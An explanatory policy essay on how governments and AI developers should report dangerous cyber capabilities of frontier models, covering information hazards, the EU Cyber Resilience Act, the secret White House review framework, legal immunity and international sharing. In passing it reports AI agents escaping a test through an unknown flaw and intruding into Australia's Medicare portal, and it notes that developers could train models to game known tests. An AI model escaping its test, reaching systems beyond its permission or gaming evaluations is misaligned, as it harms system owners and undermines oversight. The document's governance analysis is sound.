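An office that collects warnings about dangerous AI models holds information worth stealing. In January 2024, intruders broke into an online tool where CISA stored security assessments from chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that the intruders copied the files, but it had to warn the plants that they might have read about the plants' weak points. Reports on frontier models would be at least as attractive to a foreign intelligence service.

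Besides the risk of theft, a capability report can contain several "information hazards", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2011 term for the risk of harm from spreading true information. The most obvious is an unpatched software flaw. Even without the details, an attacker who knows the name of the affected program can point a model at it first instead of searching 200 popular programs.

A report can also show rivals what is possible. In the report on Heron, the invented model that broke into a simulated company network, results were still improving when the computing budget ran out. A foreign laboratory that read this would learn that a bigger budget is worth paying for. Competitors would be more interested in the customer list and the release date. But a leak does harm only if readers learn something new from it, and AISI has already published the finding that bigger budgets help.

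### The EU's store of exploited flaws

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of hardware and software, will show whether governments can run such a store safely. Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 has required manufacturers to send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their products. The warning goes to a national computer emergency team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which runs the reporting platform.

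In October 2023, while lawmakers were still negotiating, dozens of security specialists objected in an open letter. They warned that many government agencies would get a running list of unfixed flaws, which spies might use or steal. They wanted lawmakers to require reports only once a fix was available and to ban the use of reports for surveillance or attacks. Lawmakers kept the 24-hour deadline.

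The risk of theft grows with the number of recipients. Suppose each of the EU's 27 countries had a 2% chance of having its copies stolen in a given year. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 42%.

The act reduces what a thief could learn from stolen reports. In the 24-hour warning, the manufacturer discloses little more than that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a certain product, and where it sells that product. Within 72 hours, it adds a general description and its view of how sensitive the information is. The full account isn't due until 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The national team can delay passing a report to other countries, and in exceptional cases even ENISA gets only an outline.

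The act's narrow trigger, which covers only flaws that attackers have exploited, is probably the best protection. Each flaw in the store is already known to at least one attacker, so a thief gains less than from a list of flaws that only an AI developer has found. The act doesn't require reports of flaws found through good-faith testing, so it would leave out most of what Mythos Preview found. China's 2021 rule also covers flaws that nobody has exploited, so it creates a more dangerous store.

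The trigger also may not cover an AI agent that breaks out of a test. It applies when a "malicious actor" has used a flaw without the system owner's permission, and the agent may not count as one. If agents again used an unknown flaw to escape, as OpenAI's did in July, the maker of the flawed product could argue that it had nothing to report.

The duty was less than three months old in early December 2026, and ENISA's first report on trends isn't due until September 2028. Even a quiet first year would prove little about the platform's security, since a competent spy who got in would try to stay unnoticed. An AI reporting rule can still copy the act's order of reporting, with a short warning first and the technical details after the fix.

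### Sorting the report on Heron

The compliance officer who prepares Heron's report has to decide what to leave out, what to send in confidence, what to delay and what to publish. For each item, the officer can ask whether the recipient needs it to act, and what someone who stole it could do with it.

Exploit code and exact prompts meet neither criterion, so the developer should keep them out of the report and let officials who doubt the result inspect them at its offices.

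It is harder to decide how to report the name of the mail server in which Heron found three flaws. CISA can't help anyone protect the server without knowing which one it is, but if the report names it, anyone who steals the report will know where to look. The officer could write "a popular mail server" in the report and give the name to one designated official over a secure line. The public should hear the name only once there is a patch and most operators have installed it, because attackers often work out a flaw by comparing the old and new versions of a program. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally waits 30 days after a patch before it publishes details.

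This is urgent because thirty customers will get Heron on 3 May, and any of them could then find the same flaws. If operators need 30 days to install a patch, the server's maker has to finish it by 3 April. If the maker can't, the developer should postpone the release or block Heron from working on that program.

Under US rules, only officials can classify information, and only if the government owns, produces or controls it, so a company can't classify its own findings. But if an officer suspects that a finding involves military secrets, for example because Heron can break into a radio that only the armed forces use, the officer should call the receiving office and ask for a classified channel before putting anything in an email.

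The table sorts the main contents of the finished file, including two items that officials add themselves.

| Item | Part | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Heron broke into a simulated company network without human help, and nobody has tested it against a security team | Public, by 3 May | Defenders can prepare, and the statement is too general to help an attacker |
| The outside testers agree with the developer | Public, by 3 May | Readers can judge how far to trust the claim |
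| Success rate, tools and computing budget | Confidential | Officials need them to check the claim, but they show rivals how much effort pays off |
| Names of the 30 customers | Confidential | They are a trade secret, and thieves would know where else to look for the model |
| Name of the mail server | Confidential, then public | It helps attackers until operators have installed the patch |
| Heron's score on the NSA's own tests | Classified | It could reveal what the agency tests for |
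| A military command uses the same mail server | Classified | It tells an enemy what to attack |

When writing the confidential part, the officer should assume that someone will eventually steal it, and leave out anything that would make the theft dangerous rather than just embarrassing.

Publishing too little about a real finding can also do harm, as it did in the autumn of 2026. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that rumours that AI had broken widely used encryption spread for two weeks, including false claims about RSA, one of the best-known methods. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on work by an unreleased model. One described new ways for a future quantum computer to attack two recent encryption standards, but they would take an impossibly large number of operations. The other three supported the security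 of this type of encryption.

Two days later, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that several AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption "currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. But in a separate notice, the NSA called the discoveries and quantum computing together a "significant threat". In ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, a security executive said the two statements were about different questions, because spies can collect encrypted data now and decrypt it years later. That reading is sensible, but the agencies should have explained it themselves. Readers also couldn't easily tell whether officials meant Anthropic's papers or something still secret.

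A public notice about a confidential finding should therefore disclose that a problem exists and state which systems are safe. A sentence saying that RSA was unaffected would have given attackers almost no useful information.

### What the White House withholds

The White House has refused to publish any of the seven-page framework that lets developers volunteer their models for government review. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tests and thresholds are classified but the framework is not, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even say that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

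On 1 September 2026, the non-profit Protect Democracy sued four federal offices under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets people request government records. Its *Complaint* (2026) seeks the text of the framework, the terms and names of participants, the legal authority for the programme, and similar information about the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. The group says it is not seeking the classified tests or thresholds. A White House official had reportedly acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said this didn't mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone.

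The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and a coalition from the left and right wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. In October, two Democratic senators wrote to ask how much influence the industry had had on it, Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*.

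None of this worked. The administration declined to produce the key documents despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The most detailed account of its letter of 30 October comes from a little-known site, in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The government found 30 records with 60 pages in total and withheld every page:

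- the framework itself, dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order from May, which the government cites as its record on legal authority
- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, naming the "trusted partners" cleared for early access to a model

The government relied partly on FOIA's first exemption, which covers only properly classified information. That is hard to reconcile with the official's statement in August that the framework was unclassified. US rules let an agency classify a document after someone has requested it if a senior official takes part, but the government would have to show that this happened. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by early November.

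### The case for secrecy

The administration has good reasons to keep much of this secret. A developer that knew the tests could train its model to do badly on them. The tests may also draw on the NSA's knowledge of real intrusions, so publishing them could show foreign spies which of their methods the agency has noticed. Even if only the threshold were published, a foreign laboratory could measure its own model against it and learn whether US officials would consider the model dangerous.

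The list of trusted partners would also be useful to a thief. It shows which companies have an unreleased model, and some of them are probably easier to steal from than the developer. The government says it derived the names from confidential customer lists companies submitted. Companies might stop submitting such lists to a voluntary programme if the names became public.

A columnist for Semafor says the review gives the government a head start in offensive and defensive cyber operations, which it would want to keep private anyway. The columnist also thinks there is little to hide yet, because nobody can certify that a model is safe, just as nobody in the 1920s knew how to make flying as safe as it is now. On this view, publishing the rules would suggest that officials know more than they do, and might make early mistakes harder to correct.

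The arguments for secrecy are convincing for the tests, the scores and the current partners' names, but much weaker for the framework's text. An enemy gains little from knowing when the 30 days start or how a company can appeal, and smaller developers have to guess at terms the largest ones have already read. The case for secrecy is weakest for the legal authority, because knowing which statute the government relies on doesn't help anyone carry out a cyberattack. The government can reasonably protect its lawyers' advice, but it could still name the law in one sentence.

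Secrecy also makes it harder to catch officials who misuse their power. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally when it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she found the government wanted to punish the company for criticising it, and that she wrote "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check". She could reach this conclusion because she could compare the Pentagon's claims with its own records. A judge can read classified records in private, but only after someone has learned enough to sue.

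Some forms of oversight don't require publication. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. It proposes having the tests checked by federally funded research centres such as MITRE, which already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Publishing the criteria would show water companies how to qualify without revealing to spies which companies have qualified.

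The existing checks on the process are weaker. The outside auditors that developers have promised to hire will examine the companies, not the government. Two former officials quoted in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) said that CAISI staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. This arrangement could bring the centre more money and attention, but it could also make staff reluctant to deliver bad news about a favoured company.

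### Publishing the threshold but not the tests

De Mooy suggests a compromise modelled on export controls for encryption. For decades, the government has published the technical limits in these controls, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. A company could look up the limit and know whether it needed a licence.

Key length works well as a published limit because anyone can check it and get the same answer. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so guessing a 56-bit key takes up to 65,536 times as many tries as guessing a 40-bit one. But a published limit can still hint at a government's abilities. In the 1990s, when the US allowed easy export of many products with 40-bit keys, people suspected that the NSA could break them.

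Hacking ability has no simple measure comparable to key length in encryption. Developers couldn't tell whether a model met a threshold of 80% on a secret test, but publishing the test would let them train for it. De Mooy proposes a public screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether they face a review. Classified tests would then decide the outcome of that review.

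For example, officials could publish a rule that any model able to finish an undefended cyber range even once must go to the NSA for testing. If 12 models a year met this condition and the NSA found that four passed its secret threshold, the other eight would have been reviewed unnecessarily. Those reviews would do less harm than missing one of the four. The NSA would also need a way to require testing for a model whose results stayed suspiciously close to the public limit.

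De Mooy also wants developers to be able to predict, before training ends, whether a model will face review. They can do this reliably only with the compute version of the screen.

The government should publish the framework, the public screen, the categories of capability it cares about and its legal authority. It should keep the tests and individual scores secret, and release the partners' names after a model goes on general sale, except where a name would reveal a particular weakness. This would meet most of Protect Democracy's requests while revealing very little to foreign spies.

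### Why frank reports create legal risk

Developers have their own reasons to want secrecy. A useful incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want the same information. Negligence cases often depend on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. If a criminal used Heron to break into a hospital's mail server in June, the hospital's lawyers could cite a report from March in which the developer said Heron was capable of this.

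In November 2026, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI to freeze the development of frontier AI, citing the risk of cyberattacks among other dangers (Nagle, 2026, *Just the Docs*). Shareholders could also sue any listed developer that told the government about a serious risk but gave investors a more optimistic account. Anthropic filed in October to sell shares to the public.

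Silence also has legal risks, since a company that knew about a danger and told nobody will look worse in court than one that reported it. But lawyers can see the legal risk of a frank sentence immediately, and will see the risk of omitting it only if something goes wrong. Without some protection, a developer will probably still report but say as little as it can.

### Confidentiality, exemption and immunity

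Confidentiality limits what officials can do with a report, for example by forbidding them to show it to competitors. It doesn't stop a court from ordering the company to hand over its own copy. It also lets officials hide their failures. If an agency received the Heron report in March and did nothing, and hospitals lost their email in June, confidentiality would protect the agency as well as the developer.

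An exemption from FOIA stops journalists and rivals from getting the government's copy of the report. It doesn't protect the company's own copy, and FOIA's exemptions don't entitle an agency to withhold records from Congress. These limits could soon matter. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will control both houses from January and have signalled that they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Agencies could also abuse an overly broad exemption by applying it to their own rules. In October the White House withheld its framework, relying partly on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, a law meant to encourage companies to share information about threats.

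That law also shows why protection has to last. According to Protect Democracy, it lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and Congress has since extended it only for short periods. A developer deciding whether to send a frank report needs to know that the protection will still apply if someone sues later.

Limited immunity is the only one of these remedies that addresses lawsuits directly. The 2022 law on cyber incidents in critical infrastructure is a good model. Nobody can use a report required by that law, or drafts written solely to prepare it, as evidence in court. A victim can still use the company's ordinary emails and logs to prove what happened. The Cyber Resilience Act gives less protection, providing only that reporting does not itself increase a company's liability.

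| Protection | What it prevents | What it doesn't prevent | Likely abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Officials passing the report to rivals or the press | A court order for the company's copy | Officials hide a warning they ignored |
| Exemption from FOIA | Public requests for the government's copy | Lawsuits and demands from Congress | Agencies hide their own rules and decisions |
| Limited immunity | Use of the report as evidence | Claims based on other evidence | A company reports a danger, then carries on as if reporting had excused it |

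Immunity can also be too broad. If it covered the underlying conduct as well as the report, a developer could file a report on Heron, release the model without safeguards and leave the hospital with no legal claim. The protection should therefore apply only to the report itself, and should never excuse a developer from warning a victim. A developer that lies or deliberately misses the deadline should lose it.

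A good rule would combine all three remedies and put time limits on the first two. An inspector general could review each report after, say, two years and release any parts that had become harmless. Officials would then know that someone would eventually check how they had responded.

### Sharing between governments

A flaw in a popular mail server endangers German hospitals as much as American ones, so a report may need to go to more than one government. The US and British testing institutes already work together, as they did on the Chinese model Kimi K3. A wider network of public testing bodies, formed in November 2024, includes Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. Shared test methods let one member use another's results without repeating the work or handling the model itself.

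Passing on a company's confidential report is more difficult. The developer may have agreed to share it only with CAISI, and every extra recipient gives thieves another target. Intelligence services deal with this partly by forbidding recipients to pass information on without the supplier's consent. They also write less sensitive versions of reports for a wider group of readers. The US could write such a version for Heron, giving allies the public part and the name of the mail server but not the developer's customers or test methods.

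Sharing reports between governments could have shortened Australia's wait to hear about the intrusion into its Medicare portal. If a rule had required OpenAI to tell a US office within 72 hours of finding the intrusion, that office could have called the Australian government the same day. Requiring the company to notify the victim directly would be quicker still, but a second route through government helps when the company can't tell whose system its agent reached.

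Allies may not be able to rely much on the US testing centre. It has had no permanent leader for months, has stopped publishing its research and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of the UK's AISI, according to the Associated Press. For now, AISI may be the better place to coordinate technical warnings, at least about models that developers let it test.

Governments that don't trust each other can share far less, but they have a strong reason to share some things. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power company during a test, Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the US government. A short message could explain which system the agent had reached and when, whether it still had access, and that nobody had ordered it to attack. This would reveal little about the model, whereas a full capability report would show a rival which skills to copy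 and which American systems to attack.

China might not believe the message, since a government that had ordered an attack would say the same thing. The message would be more credible if it arrived before China had noticed the intrusion and included a way to lock the agent out. China might also decline to take a call, as its defence minister did when his American counterpart tried to reach him after the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

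The US announced an AI incident channel with China on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, and the two sides planned to hold their next exchange by November, according to Axios. As of early December, neither government appears to have published rules for the channel or reported using it for a real incident.
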